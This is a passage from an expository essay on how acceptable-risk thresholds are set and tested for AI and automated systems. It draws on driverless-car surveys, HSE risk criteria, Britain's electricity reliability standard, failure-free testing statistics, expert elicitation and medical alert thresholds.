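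Using lane keeping is very different from riding in a car with no driver, however. Shariff and colleagues mention anecdotes of nervous passengers who quickly relaxed once inside a self-driving car, and sometimes then trusted it too much. If that is common, people in cities with driverless taxis could come to accept more risk even if the cars got no safer. Before a taxi service starts and again a year later, researchers could ask the same residents, including those who never use it, how much risk they would accept. This would be a better test than comparing riders with non-riders, because people who are already comfortable with the technology are more likely to take a ride.

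This research can easily miss people outside the car. The survey that Saravanos analysed excluded anyone who almost never drives, and Shariff and colleagues asked what would persuade people to ride. Pedestrians might answer differently, though not necessarily more strictly. Rafe and Das cite a 2018 study in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed autonomous vehicles more favourably than regular drivers did, perhaps because human drivers already endanger them.

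Rafe and Das expected people who worry about bad driving in their area to be more open to AI drivers, and tested this on data from a 2024 survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They found a small effect of this kind, but worried people were also less enthusiastic about AI in general, which nearly cancelled it out.

Averages can hide such differences. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) sorted 5,255 participants in the same Pew survey into four groups by their pattern of answers about AI: "concerned pragmatists" (43%), people in "extreme alarm" (29%), "moderate skeptics" (18%) and the "AI ambivalent" (11%). How people compared AI with human drivers depended more on their trust in AI than on their level of concern, which agrees with the results from China and South Korea.

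### An Australian survey about catastrophe

Unlike car crashes, whose scale is known, some AI risks could affect a whole society. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports results from the 2025 Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA) of 933 Australians. In the survey, 94% of participants expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the chance of dying is about one in 30 million per flight. To cut the risk of a catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, 80% supported delaying advanced AI by ten years, and a majority supported even a 50-year delay. About half would refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe even in return for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years.

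The question about delay works like a single round of a choice experiment. People who supported the delay chose to wait ten more years for the benefits of advanced AI in order to cut the risk from 5% to 0.5%. If each year counts equally, they would accept at most 0.45 percentage points of extra risk to get advanced AI a year sooner. Their answer doesn't mean they find a 0.5% risk acceptable, because the only other option was 5%.

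Refusing the 1% risk is hard to explain as self-interest. For someone with 40 years left to live, a 1% chance of immediate death shortens life by 0.4 years on average, while the promised benefit is nearly 20 years. People who refused may have been thinking of their children or of humanity's future, and a catastrophe that kills everyone is much worse than one's own death. They may also have doubted that AI would deliver the benefits, or objected to anyone risking other people's lives. These reasons would call for different policies, because doubters might change their minds if AI delivered the benefits, but people who object to risking others' lives probably would not.

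The 94% figure is harder to interpret. Noetel's article reports the answers but not the exact questions, and "expect" can mean either "predict" or "demand". Participants might also have had different systems in mind, such as a chatbot, an autopilot or a future superintelligence. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) refers readers to a technical report from November 2025, and anyone basing a limit on the figure should check the wording there first.

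### Testing the "4,000 times" comparison

Noetel combines the aviation result with expert forecasts and concludes that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than the public expects. Commercial flights kill about 150 people a year, and 4,000 times that is 600,000. AI has killed far fewer people than this. The figure is an expected value, calculated by multiplying the chance of a future catastrophe by the number of people it would kill and spreading the result over the years.

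Noetel gives forecasts of the chance of catastrophe by 2100 that range from 2% to 12%. An average of 600,000 deaths a year for 75 years comes to 45 million. A catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening would have to kill 2.25 billion people (45 million ÷ 0.02) to produce that average. The ratio depends heavily on the assumed death toll.

| Deaths if the catastrophe happens | Average per year at a 2% chance by 2100 | Compared with aviation |
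|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 270 | 2 times |
| 100 million | 27,000 | 180 times |
| 2.25 billion | 600,000 | 4,000 times |
| 8 billion | 2.1 million | 14,000 times |

The two sides of the comparison also rest on different kinds of evidence. Aviation's death rate comes from counting accidents over billions of passenger journeys. Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, so its probability is a judgement. Noetel points out that the forecasters have good records in prediction tournaments, but tournaments mostly score questions that resolve within a few years. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected the judgements of 272 experts over several rounds and used a five-year horizon. Its forecasts for 2030 could also be wrong, but people will be able to check them soon.

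Passengers also choose to fly, but nobody can opt out of a global catastrophe. If Starr was right that people accept less risk when it is imposed on them, the comparison makes the risk from AI look more acceptable than it is.

Even if the forecasts are ten times too high, the risk of a catastrophe on this scale would still make AI 400 times as risky as aviation. But aviation's record isn't a workable limit for catastrophic risk, because nobody could tell whether AI had met it. Matching it would mean reducing the chance of a catastrophe that kills 2.25 billion people by 2100 from 2% to one in 200,000, and no forecaster has a track record that could distinguish one in 200,000 from one in 2,000.

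### How far to trust the answers

The wording of a question can change how large a risk seems. According to Noetel, the SARA question about delay described the benefit as a cut in the risk of a catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. The same benefit sounds much smaller when described as a rise in the chance of avoiding a catastrophe from 95% to 99.5%, and that wording might have won less support.

Even careful researchers can write confusing questions about acceptable risk. In their second study, Shariff and colleagues asked how much safer a car must be "before you would choose to buy one". They explained safety as a lifetime chance of dying in a crash, but had people answer with the percentage of drivers the car must be safer than. Someone who answered 80 might have meant safer than 80% of drivers or 80% fewer deaths. In the expert study of AI risks, six people thought aloud as they completed a draft,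 which revealed some problems of this kind before the survey was run. A team that asks the public to set a risk limit could test its questions the same way with a few bus drivers and pensioners.

Many people struggle to tell a risk of one in 100,000 from one in a million, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, and may treat both as "tiny" or both as "somebody dies". Researchers can check for this by showing half of the participants a risk ten times larger than the one they show the other half. If the same share of each group accepts it, people are probably expressing a feeling about AI rather than responding to the number. It also helps to express the risk as deaths per year in a city the size of the participant's own.

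Survey participants also don't bear the consequences of their answers. A participant can demand a perfect car without having to walk until one exists, or support a ten-year delay without losing a relative whom a new drug might have saved. The Australians might have answered differently if the question had described the harm a delay would cause. But behaviour is an imperfect measure of the risk people accept, because people who use a risky product may not know the risk.

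Results from one year or country may not apply in another. Xinhua's *Majority of Australians believe AI risks outweigh benefits* (2026) reports that 65% of Australians surveyed by the Lowy Institute, a think tank, said AI's potential risks outweighed its potential benefits to society, up from 52% in 2024. It also cites a Pew survey of more than 30 countries in which Australians were among the most likely to be more concerned than excited about AI. Even within a country, many samples are unrepresentative. Liu's interviewers approached people in parks, shopping malls and bus stations, and most of the follow-up participants were students.

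### Using the data anyway

Someone has to set a limit on risk even if nobody measures what the public will accept. A rough measurement of public tolerance is better than a guess by a company that profits from a loose limit. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that neither engineers nor companies certifying themselves should decide what failure rate is acceptable. It adds that for AI in emergency response, collision avoidance and urgent medical triage, regulators have no consensus or accident record to draw on. Companies might not consult the public on their own initiative. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) looked for signs that developers had consulted people about acceptable risk, and found none at one company.

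People in the United States, China and South Korea held machines to a stricter standard than humans, whether they moved a slider, rated a list of risks or read about two equally safe taxis. These findings are solid enough to reject a taxi company's claim that the public supports a car that merely matches the average driver, but not to choose between a car that is three times as safe and one that is five times as safe.

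A regulator also has reasons to set a different requirement from the one people say they want. Shariff and colleagues cite an estimate by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that allowing self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than human drivers could save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting until they are nearly perfect. The cars can save those lives only if people use them, and only 11% said they would ride in one that was 10% safer. Liu and colleagues worry that early crashes would put even more people off. But they don't propose writing "4–5 times" straight into law, because cars that can't drive on real roads may never gain the experience they need to become that safe.

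A citizens' panel could weigh these arguments better than someone answering a survey in ten minutes. Organisers could show the panel the survey results, ask each member privately for the highest risk they would accept, and ask again after they have questioned engineers and people at risk. If the members' limits change a lot, the survey answers probably reflected unfamiliarity as much as values.

The grid operator could run its choice experiment twice, once with a random sample and once with households where someone depends on a ventilator, and bring both results to the panel. Members would then see how much less risk the ventilator households accept for the same discount.

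## Writing a risk threshold as a number and testing a system against it

After the grid operator's panel has seen the survey results and agreed roughly how much risk is tolerable, someone has to turn its answer into a number with a unit. "One in 10,000" could be the chance that a particular customer dies in a year, that the controller fails in an hour, or that an accident kills 50 people. A system can meet the threshold under one reading and fail it under another, and some readings take far more evidence to test.

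### A limit for each person

The simplest form of threshold caps the yearly risk to any individual. For each kind of accident, an analyst multiplies three numbers, then adds up the results:

individual risk = sum of (accidents per year × chance of exposure × chance of death if exposed)

Suppose the invented grid has one emergency a year, the controller disconnects 5% of customers each time, and the power cut kills one in 1,000 of the ventilator patients who are disconnected. If the controller chooses customers at random, each ventilator patient's yearly risk of dying this way is 1 × 0.05 × 0.001, or one in 20,000.

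The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, publishes limits to compare this with. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) suggests a maximum yearly risk of death of one in 1,000 for workers, and one in 10,000 for members of the public who bear a risk for society's benefit. It treats a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. The ventilator patient's risk falls between these limits, where a risk is tolerable only if the operator has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable. HSE says it still relies on this framework, which dates from 1988.

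The upper limits are generous. HSE says they "rarely bite" because they are based on the activities hardest to control. In 1999/2000 the death rate in construction was one in 21,438, so a company that only just met the limit for workers would have about 20 times that death rate.

### A limit on disasters

A societal risk curve plots the frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. Unlike a cap on individual risk, it takes account of whether people die one at a time or all at once. HSE considers the risk from a major industrial site intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people is greater than 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from a study of the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, but it began as a political judgement. Parliament discussed the risk there, and ministers decided that it was just tolerable after improvements.

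HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covered sites with major accident hazards and which HSE has since withdrawn, extended the single point to other numbers of deaths. It assumed that an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare:

F(N) ≤ (1/5,000) × (50/N) = 0.01/N

Suppose the grid controller could cause two kinds of accident, one that kills 10 people once in 2,000 years and one that kills 200 people once in 10,000 years.

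| Deaths | Frequency per 10,000 years | Limit per 10,000 years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 6 | 10 | Pass |
| 50 or more | 1 | 2 | Pass |
| 200 or more | 1 | 0.5 | Fail |

The controller meets HSE's published criterion for 50 deaths but fails the extended criterion at 200. Someone who dreads large disasters would want a steeper line, perhaps one that requires an accident ten times as deadly to be a hundred times as rare. A grid operator would also have to justify using the line at all, since HSE warns that its criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations.

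### Spending until the cost is out of proportion

In the middle band, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* traces the test to a 1949 case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, in which the Court of Appeal held that an owner may refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. As a formula, the owner may refuse if

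cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor.

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* works through the example of a chemical plant that will run for 25 years and has a one-in-100,000 chance of exploding each year. An explosion would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200.

| Harm | Number × value per case (2003) | × 1/100,000 × 25 years |
|---|---|---|
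| Deaths | 20 × £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injuries | 40 × £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injuries | 100 × £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injuries | 200 × £300 | £15 |
| Total | | £9,283 |

With a disproportion factor of 10, the company should be ready to spend about £93,000 to eliminate the risk. The figure is this low, even though the explosion would kill 20 people, because the explosion is very unlikely. If the analyst has underestimated its probability by a factor of ten, the company should be ready to spend about £930,000.

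HSE has no formula for the factor, which is a matter of judgement, but its rules of thumb include up to 3 for workers, 2 for the public at low risk and 10 for the public at high risk. The withdrawn HSE guidance let assessors raise the factor where a site is near a hospital or many children or elderly people. A company can't use the calculation to excuse an intolerable risk, and HSE doesn't accept the calculation as an argument against established good practice unless the alternative is clearly at least as effective.

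### Comparing with the existing system, or with nothing

A regulator can avoid putting a price on life by requiring a new system to be at least as safe as the one it replaces, or *k* times as safe:

new risk ≤ existing risk ÷ *k*

American roads have had roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles in recent years. A driverless car would have to match that rate if *k* is 1, or reduce it to 0.24 if *k* is 5, a value near the ratio in the Chinese and South Korean surveys. The rule is easy to explain, but it carries over the existing system's faults. Participants in both surveys thought human drivers already killed too many people.

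The last form sets an absolute failure probability, δ, without reference to any earlier system:

probability of failure per hour ≤ δ

*Bounding the Black Box* gives aviation's limit on failures of critical functions, such as flight control, as one in a billion per hour. Suppose a million cars had an automatic braking system that failed at exactly this rate, and each car drove 300 hours a year. Together they would have 0.3 failures a year, or about one every three years. Ten million cars would have three failures a year and still comply, so a limit per hour doesn't cap the total harm.

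### How a survey became three hours a year

Great Britain's electricity reliability standard began with a survey of households and small firms. The survey used a choice experiment, the method described in the previous section, to estimate how much money they would accept in return for a power cut. The UK government's *Reliability Standard Methodology* (2013) combined their answers into a "value of lost load" of £16,950 per megawatt-hour (£16.95 per kilowatt-hour). It put the cost of a new gas-fired plant for peak demand at £47.18 a year for each kilowatt of capacity.

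An extra kilowatt of capacity helps only when supply is short. In each of those hours it saves one kilowatt-hour, worth £16.95 to customers. Building more is therefore worthwhile until the number of short hours falls to

£47.18 ÷ £16.95 = 2.78 hours a year.

The UK government's *Electricity Capacity Regulations 2014* set the standard at "3 hours of expected loss of load per capacity year".

The result depends heavily on whose answers count.

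| Whose value of lost load | £ per megawatt-hour | Standard, hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Households only | 10,290 | 4.59 |
| Small firms only | 35,490 | 1.33 |
| Both, weighted by electricity use | 16,950 | 2.78 |

When the UK government also used high and low estimates of the plant's cost, its results ranged from 0.9 to 6.4 hours. Its analysts valued a power cut at the payment people would accept for one, rather than the amount they would pay to avoid one. The first figure was larger, so it gave a stricter standard. They left out large industrial users, assuming these could adjust their demand or take part in the capacity market. Because the answers were averaged, a household with a ventilator could affect the result only as one answer among many.

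The three-hour standard is still in force. CMS's *Capacity Market reset*, a law firm's briefing, confirms that the government has kept it for the next auctions, in which it pays companies to have power stations available. Shanks (2026), in *Security of Electricity Supply*, a letter from the energy minister, schedules them for March 2027. But the inputs are more than ten years old, and the government's own expert panel wants a review, according to DESNZ's *Panel of Technical Experts Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (2026). (DESNZ is the energy department and NESO is the national system operator.)

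The consultancy NERA has since repeated the survey. Its *Study on the Value of Lost Load (VoLL) in Great Britain* found a value of £23,271 per megawatt-hour, compared with £23,575 for the old estimate in 2025 prices. On consistent prices, the new survey alone would move the standard only from 2.78 to 2.82 hours, so any larger change would have to come from the cost of the plant. Dividing the 2013 cost of a power station by the new value would give about two hours, but that mixes prices from different years. People now want less compensation for a short power cut, but they also use less electricity, so the value per megawatt-hour has hardly changed.

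In practice, Britain buys more security than the standard requires. The UK government's *Panel of Technical Experts Report* (2024) noted that the proposed target for one auction corresponded to about 0.1 hours a year. In 2026 the panel accepted another safety margin on top of the operator's usual calculation, but said the government should make the standard and its actual choices consistent. It also noted that a blackout would damage the operator's reputation, while the operator pays none of the cost of buying too much capacity. The panel had no evidence, however, that the operator had substantially exploited this position.

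DESNZ explains that in British law "loss of load" begins when the operator starts emergency measures, which may prevent anyone from being cut off. Three hours of "loss of load" is therefore much less severe than three hours of blackout. But the value of lost load apparently came from the cost of real disconnections, so the formula probably overstates what each hour of "loss of load" costs customers.

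### What an average can hide

An average of three hours a year could mean three hours every winter or 60 hours in one winter out of 20. People can prepare much more easily for the first. In *Resource Adequacy and Capacity Procurement*, Dent, Sanchez and colleagues (2023) criticise the usual averages for similar reasons, show that Britain's risk profile changes substantially with the amount of wind power, and demonstrate measures that give more weight to bad outcomes. *Exploring reliability standard metrics in net zero transition*, a study for the government by LCP Delta and Frontier Economics, also warns that the three-hour measure may not reflect the new risks. One remedy is to add a second limit, such as at most a 1% chance of more than 20 hours in any year.

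Averaging risk over people can be worse. Suppose the controller always disconnects the same line first because that is technically easiest, and the line supplies the homes of 40 ventilator patients. With one emergency a year and one death per 1,000 patients cut off, the expected number of deaths is 0.04 a year. Averaged over the region's million customers, the risk is one in 25 million a year, far below the level HSE regards as broadly acceptable. For each of the 40 patients, it is one in 1,000 a year, ten times HSE's limit for the public.

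HSE faced the same problem with gas safety. The public's average risk of dying in a gas accident was one in 1.51 million a year, but some landlords skipped cheap safety checks and left their tenants, often young people, at much greater risk. HSE responded with enforcement and publicity, even though the average risk was already low.

The grid operator could calculate the risk for the patient most at risk as well as for the average customer. If a backup battery costs £2,000, equipping all 40 homes would cost £80,000. At HSE's 2003 value for a life, preventing 0.04 deaths a year is worth about £53,000 a year, so the benefit would exceed the cost of the batteries within two years. The operator would have to act even if it didn't, because the risk to these patients is above the limit.

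### What a clean record proves

Engineers usually test compliance by running a system many times and counting failures. If there are none, they still can't conclude that the failure rate is zero. Suppose each trial has the same probability *p* of failure, and one trial doesn't affect another. The chance that *n* trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, set that chance to 5%:

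(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 1,000 braking tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. The true rate may be much lower, but if it were higher than 0.3%, 1,000 tests in a row without a failure would happen less than one time in 20.

The same rule shows how far driverless cars must travel to prove they cause no more deaths than human drivers. At the human rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, the distance is 3 ÷ 0.000000012, or 250 million miles without a death. Proving that they are five times as safe would take 1.25 billion miles without a death. Testing against aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one vehicle running nonstop.

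A test that allows no failures also rejects many good systems. A car that is twice as safe as a human driver would cause 1.5 deaths on average in 250 million miles, so it has only a 22% chance of driving that far without a death. Letting the test continue after a death would be fairer. The upper bound is about 4.7/*n* with one death and 6.3/*n* with two, so the car could still pass after 395 million or 525 million miles.

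All this holds only if the trials resemble real use. A hundred million miles driven on wide, dry streets provide little evidence of how safely a vehicle will drive on a narrow road in snow.

### The record of driverless cars

Waymo runs the best-documented driverless taxi service. It reported 127 million miles without a human driver up to September 2025, about half the distance needed to test a threshold for deaths. By then, its cars had been involved in fatal crashes. In one, in San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. The Waymo hardly caused that death, but statistics for human drivers include such crashes, so a fair comparison has to count them for Waymo too.

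Injuries are more common than deaths, so a system's injury rate can be tested sooner. Waymo reported about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. In a 2024 study of insurance claims, researchers from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found two liability claims for injury in 25.3 million miles, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers. With two events, the upper bound is 6.3 claims, about a quarter of the human figure. This is strong evidence that the cars cause fewer injuries than human drivers where they operate.

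But Waymo chose the cities and supplied the driving data for both comparisons, and its employees helped with the analysis. The results don't carry over to other companies' cars. Outsiders can't easily do the same calculation for those cars, because the US government's crash reports don't include the miles each company has driven. Fewer injuries also don't guarantee a matching fall in deaths, since a system could avoid ordinary collisions and still have a rare fault that kills people.

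### Certifying a system by sampling

*Bounding the Black Box* proposes a way to test AI systems before they are used on the road. A public authority sets δ, the acceptable failure probability, and the range of conditions the system must handle, such as the amount of glare. Engineers then test the system against both. The paper gives no method for choosing δ, but it requires the authority to publish the figure and be able to defend it to the people affected. A citizens' panel could help choose δ without having to understand the test.

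To test a car's automatic brakes, engineers would start with pictures in which the system correctly recognises a pedestrian. They alter each picture many times, for example by adding glare, and record the system's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer. They fit a bell curve to each picture's scores to estimate how often an altered version would fool the system. They then average these estimates across all the pictures and add a margin for sampling error. The system gets a certificate if the result is no higher than the risk threshold, δ. An outside body can repeat the test without access to the model's internals.

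The method has a serious weakness for very small limits. It relies on Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical result, to calculate how many pictures the engineers need for a margin of *t* and a chance α of being wrong:

*n* = ln(1/α) ÷ (2*t*²)

With 99% confidence and a margin of one in 1,000, the test requires about 2.3 million pictures, which is feasible. But the paper's braking example uses aviation's limit of one in a billion. A margin that small requires 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pictures, which would take about 73,000 years to test at a million pictures a second. In an earlier check of the method on small text changes, its estimate was 94.44% when the true figure was 94.61%. That is close, but the gap of 0.17 percentage points is still 1.7 million times as large as one in a billion.

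The test starts with pedestrians the system has correctly recognised, so it also leaves out anyone the system fails to see in an unaltered picture, which may be the most dangerous kind of error. It measures failures per picture, while the limit is per hour, and a camera may take 100,000 pictures in an hour. A regulator would need separate tests for accuracy and a way to convert failures per picture into failures per hour. *Bounding the Black Box* presents the braking system as an illustration and says a full test on a deployed system is still to come.

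The proposal also lets the authority divide δ between conditions according to how often each occurs. Suppose the overall limit is 10 failures per 100,000 uses.

| Condition | Share of uses | Failures per 100,000 uses in that condition | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glare | 10% | 40 | 4 |
| Scratched lens | 1% | 200 | 2 |
| Sensor noise | 100% | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | | 9 |

The system passes, although its failure rate with a scratched lens is 20 times the overall limit. The average understates the risk to a pedestrian in front of a car with a scratched lens, so the authority would also need to set a maximum failure rate for each condition.

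### When the software changes

Driverless cars receive new software regularly, and an update can introduce a fault that no earlier version had. Strictly, then, each new version starts with no miles. If a fleet drives 20 million miles between updates, no version will cover enough miles to pass the test on its own record. Even without a death, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 15 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 12 times the human rate.

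A company therefore has to argue that most of the old evidence still applies. That is reasonable if it has changed only the map display, but much less so if it has retrained the part that recognises pedestrians. Engineers can replay recorded journeys through both versions and examine every case where the new one would act differently. Replays are limited because the other drivers in the recording can't react to what the new version does.

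*Bounding the Black Box* would require a new certificate after any material update or change in where the system operates, using the same δ and the same range of conditions. This is one of the proposal's advantages, because an automated test of two million pictures takes far less time than driving 250 million miles. The authority would have to define "material" in advance, or companies would be tempted to call every update minor.

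### Asking experts when there is no record

There may be no events to count for a controller that no one has used or a catastrophe that has never happened. Organisations then ask experts for estimates, and structured methods are meant to stop the most senior or talkative person from deciding the answer. In the Delphi method, experts give their estimates and reasons anonymously, read what the others wrote, and revise their answers over several rounds. This may resolve disagreements that arose only because experts understood the question differently. If they still disagree at the end, the spread of their answers is also informative.

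The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. For 18 of the risks, they put the chance of a catastrophe within five years above 10% if governments and companies took no extra precautions. With practical precautions, the chance was still above 10% for five risks. The highest estimate among the five most severe risks was 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%), for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. The interval describes uncertainty about the panel's average opinion, and the whole panel could be wrong in the same direction.

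The estimates are hard to use as a test of any threshold. "Catastrophe" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or severe damage to things like democracy, and people tolerate these at very different rates. The risks also overlap. If the 18 were independent, a 10% chance of each would mean an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe within five years (1 − 0.9¹⁸). The study describes the figures as expert belief rather than calibrated frequencies. They are more useful for deciding which risks to investigate first.

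Calibration weighting is a way to decide which experts to trust more. In the mathematician Roger Cooke's method, organisers include questions whose answers they know but the experts don't. For each question, each expert gives a range that should have a 90% chance of containing the true answer. An expert whose ranges contain nine answers out of ten gets more weight than one whose ranges contain four, provided the ranges aren't too wide to be useful.

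Suppose two experts estimate the chance that a grid controller causes a blackout this year. The better-calibrated expert says one in 1,000, and the other says one in ten. The simple average is about 5%, but giving the better-calibrated expert 80% of the weight lowers it to about 2%. If the operator's limit is 3%, the controller fails with the simple average and passes with the weighted one, so the organisers should set the weighting rule before they see the estimates.

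The test questions also have to resemble the real one. An engineer who accurately estimates how often transformers fail has shown some skill relevant to a new grid controller. It is much less clear which questions with known answers could test someone's ability to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe.

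## Setting the alert threshold in decision-support systems

Many decision-support systems predict a probability, such as a 7% chance that a patient has cancer. Someone has to choose the alert threshold, the probability at which the system raises an alarm or recommends action. A low threshold finds more of the people who need help but also troubles more people who don't. A limit on total errors doesn't determine the threshold, because moving it reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

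### From a value judgement to a percentage

Suppose a hospital uses a model to decide which patients to offer a biopsy. Let B be the net benefit of a biopsy to someone who has cancer, and H the net harm to someone who doesn't. If a patient's chance of cancer is *p*, the expected benefit is *p* × B and the expected harm is (1 − *p*) × H. The biopsy is worthwhile when

*p* × B > (1 − *p*) × H,

which rearranges to

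*p* > H ÷ (H + B).

If missing one cancer is as bad as 19 needless biopsies, B is 19 times H and the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) instead infers this ratio from the number of biopsies a doctor would accept to find one cancer. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer has a threshold of 10%, which implies that a missed cancer is nine times as bad as a needless biopsy.

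The threshold also depends on the treatment that follows the alert. Vickers and colleagues imagine a drug that prevents some heart attacks but causes a side effect as harmful as a heart attack in 1% of the people who take it. If the drug prevents a tenth of heart attacks, only patients whose risk of a heart attack is above 10% should take it. If it prevents a fifth, the threshold falls to 5%. A hospital that switches to a better treatment should therefore reconsider its alert threshold, even if the model hasn't changed.

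The formula works only if the predicted probabilities are right. A model that reported every risk as a tenth of its true value would still rank patients in the same order, so it would score just as well on a common accuracy measure that depends only on ranking. But it would report a patient's 40% risk as 4%, and at a 5% threshold the hospital wouldn't offer that patient a biopsy.

### Net benefit

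Net benefit measures how useful a model is at a given threshold *t*. For *n* patients,

net benefit = (true positives ÷ *n*) − (false positives ÷ *n*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*).

The last term, *t* ÷ (1 − *t*), is the weight of a false alarm relative to a caught case. At a 5% threshold it is 1/19, so 19 false alarms cancel out one caught case.

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 patients have a disease. At a 5% threshold, the model catches 80 of them and raises 300 false alarms.

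| Strategy | Cases caught | False alarms | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follow the model | 80 | 300 | 0.080 − 0.300/19 = 0.064 |
| Treat everyone | 100 | 900 | 0.100 − 0.900/19 = 0.053 |

Treating only the patients the model flags misses 20 cases that treating everyone would catch, but it spares 600 healthy people unnecessary treatment, or 30 for each missed case. Someone who thinks a missed case is as bad as 19 false alarms would therefore prefer following the model to treating everyone, while someone who thinks it is as bad as 40 would not. The second person would also want a lower threshold, at which the model would flag more patients, so an analyst would have to repeat the comparison at that threshold.

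Decision curve analysis calculates a model's net benefit at every threshold that a reasonable person might choose. In Vickers and colleagues' prostate example, the model is better than giving everyone a biopsy unless the threshold is below 2% or 3%. A hospital can therefore adopt such a model before its doctors agree on an exact threshold. The reasonable range can be wide. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* considers thresholds from 5% to 30% for sending a sample to an expert. A 5% threshold implies that a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as a needless referral, while a 30% threshold implies that it is 2.3 times as bad.

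### What patients and professionals will trade

In *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis* (2013), Boone, Mallett and colleagues asked 72 patients and 50 healthcare professionals to choose between two scans for bowel cancer. The standard scan found 85% of cancers and the enhanced scan found 95%, which meant finding one more cancer among 5,000 people. But the enhanced scan led to up to 4,250 more healthy people being sent for a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Participants made similar choices about polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. The table gives the median answers and a figure for breast screening that Boone and colleagues cite from an earlier study.

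| Who answered | False alarms accepted per extra case found | Implied threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Patients, bowel cancer | 4,250 | 0.02% |
| Professionals, bowel cancer | 1,250 | 0.08% |
| Women, breast cancer | 500 | 0.2% |
| Patients, polyps | 22 | 4% |
| Professionals, polyps | 6 | 14% |

Patients accepted more than three times as many false alarms as professionals did. The professionals were younger and richer, so their medical experience may not be the only reason for the difference. For cancer, the patients' median was the highest number offered, and 27 of the 72 would accept any number the researchers proposed.

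Taken literally, the patients' answer makes the scan pointless, because even someone with a clear standard scan should then have a colonoscopy. That person still has about a one in 3,200 chance of cancer, which is above the patients' threshold of about one in 4,250. The researchers had told participants that one colonoscopy in 500 perforates the bowel. At that rate, 4,250 extra colonoscopies would injure eight or nine people to find one more cancer. When the researchers repeated the possible harms to people who had refused to trade, about a third changed their minds.

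A newer British experiment produced very different numbers. In *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening*, Dennison, Wright and colleagues (2026) asked 1,018 people to choose between screening programmes described by their results for 1,000 people over a lifetime. The published coefficients imply that one missed cancer counted about as much as 11 false alarms, and one death as much as roughly 140. The figure of 11 is low partly because participants considered deaths separately. But even 140 is far below 4,250, perhaps because people judge numbers against the range they see, and these programmes had 200 to 500 false alarms and prevented up to seven deaths.

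About two-thirds of the participants belonged to groups that would probably choose screening even if it prevented no cancers or deaths. Only about a quarter clearly weighed benefits against harms. Members of the public who helped design the survey had recommended leaving the harms out, but the researchers kept them in. An average that includes people who don't weigh benefits against harms is a poor estimate of how much harm people would accept for a given benefit, so a hospital could use such surveys to find a range of thresholds but not to choose one.

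### Acceptable errors from AI and from people

A Copenhagen hospital department's new AI system for diagnosing knee arthritis misread its first patient. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023), in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, polled the radiology staff at a morning meeting about acceptable error rates. The 44 respondents would accept errors in an average of 11.3% of cases from human readers but only 6.8% from AI. In earlier tests, human readers had made errors in 10–14% of cases and this system in 13%, so neither would reliably have met the staff's limit for it.

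This was an informal poll in one department, and the researchers excluded a 45th person who would accept an error rate of 30% from humans and 80% from AI. Including that answer narrows the gap to 11.7% for humans and 8.4% for AI. The result agrees with the surveys on driverless cars, but it isn't enough to set an alert threshold, because a single error rate combines missed cases and false alarms. The 15% limit proposed in Snohomish County has the same problem.

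Patients may care less than staff about whether a human or an AI makes a mistake. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, a study of decisions made by AI, people with this eye condition cared much more about the error rate, and about having a second reader, than about whether the reader was human. Many people also don't know what they are comparing AI with. *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, an Australian choice experiment, found that few women knew about double reading, the existing practice of having two people check each scan.

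### A threshold for investigating families

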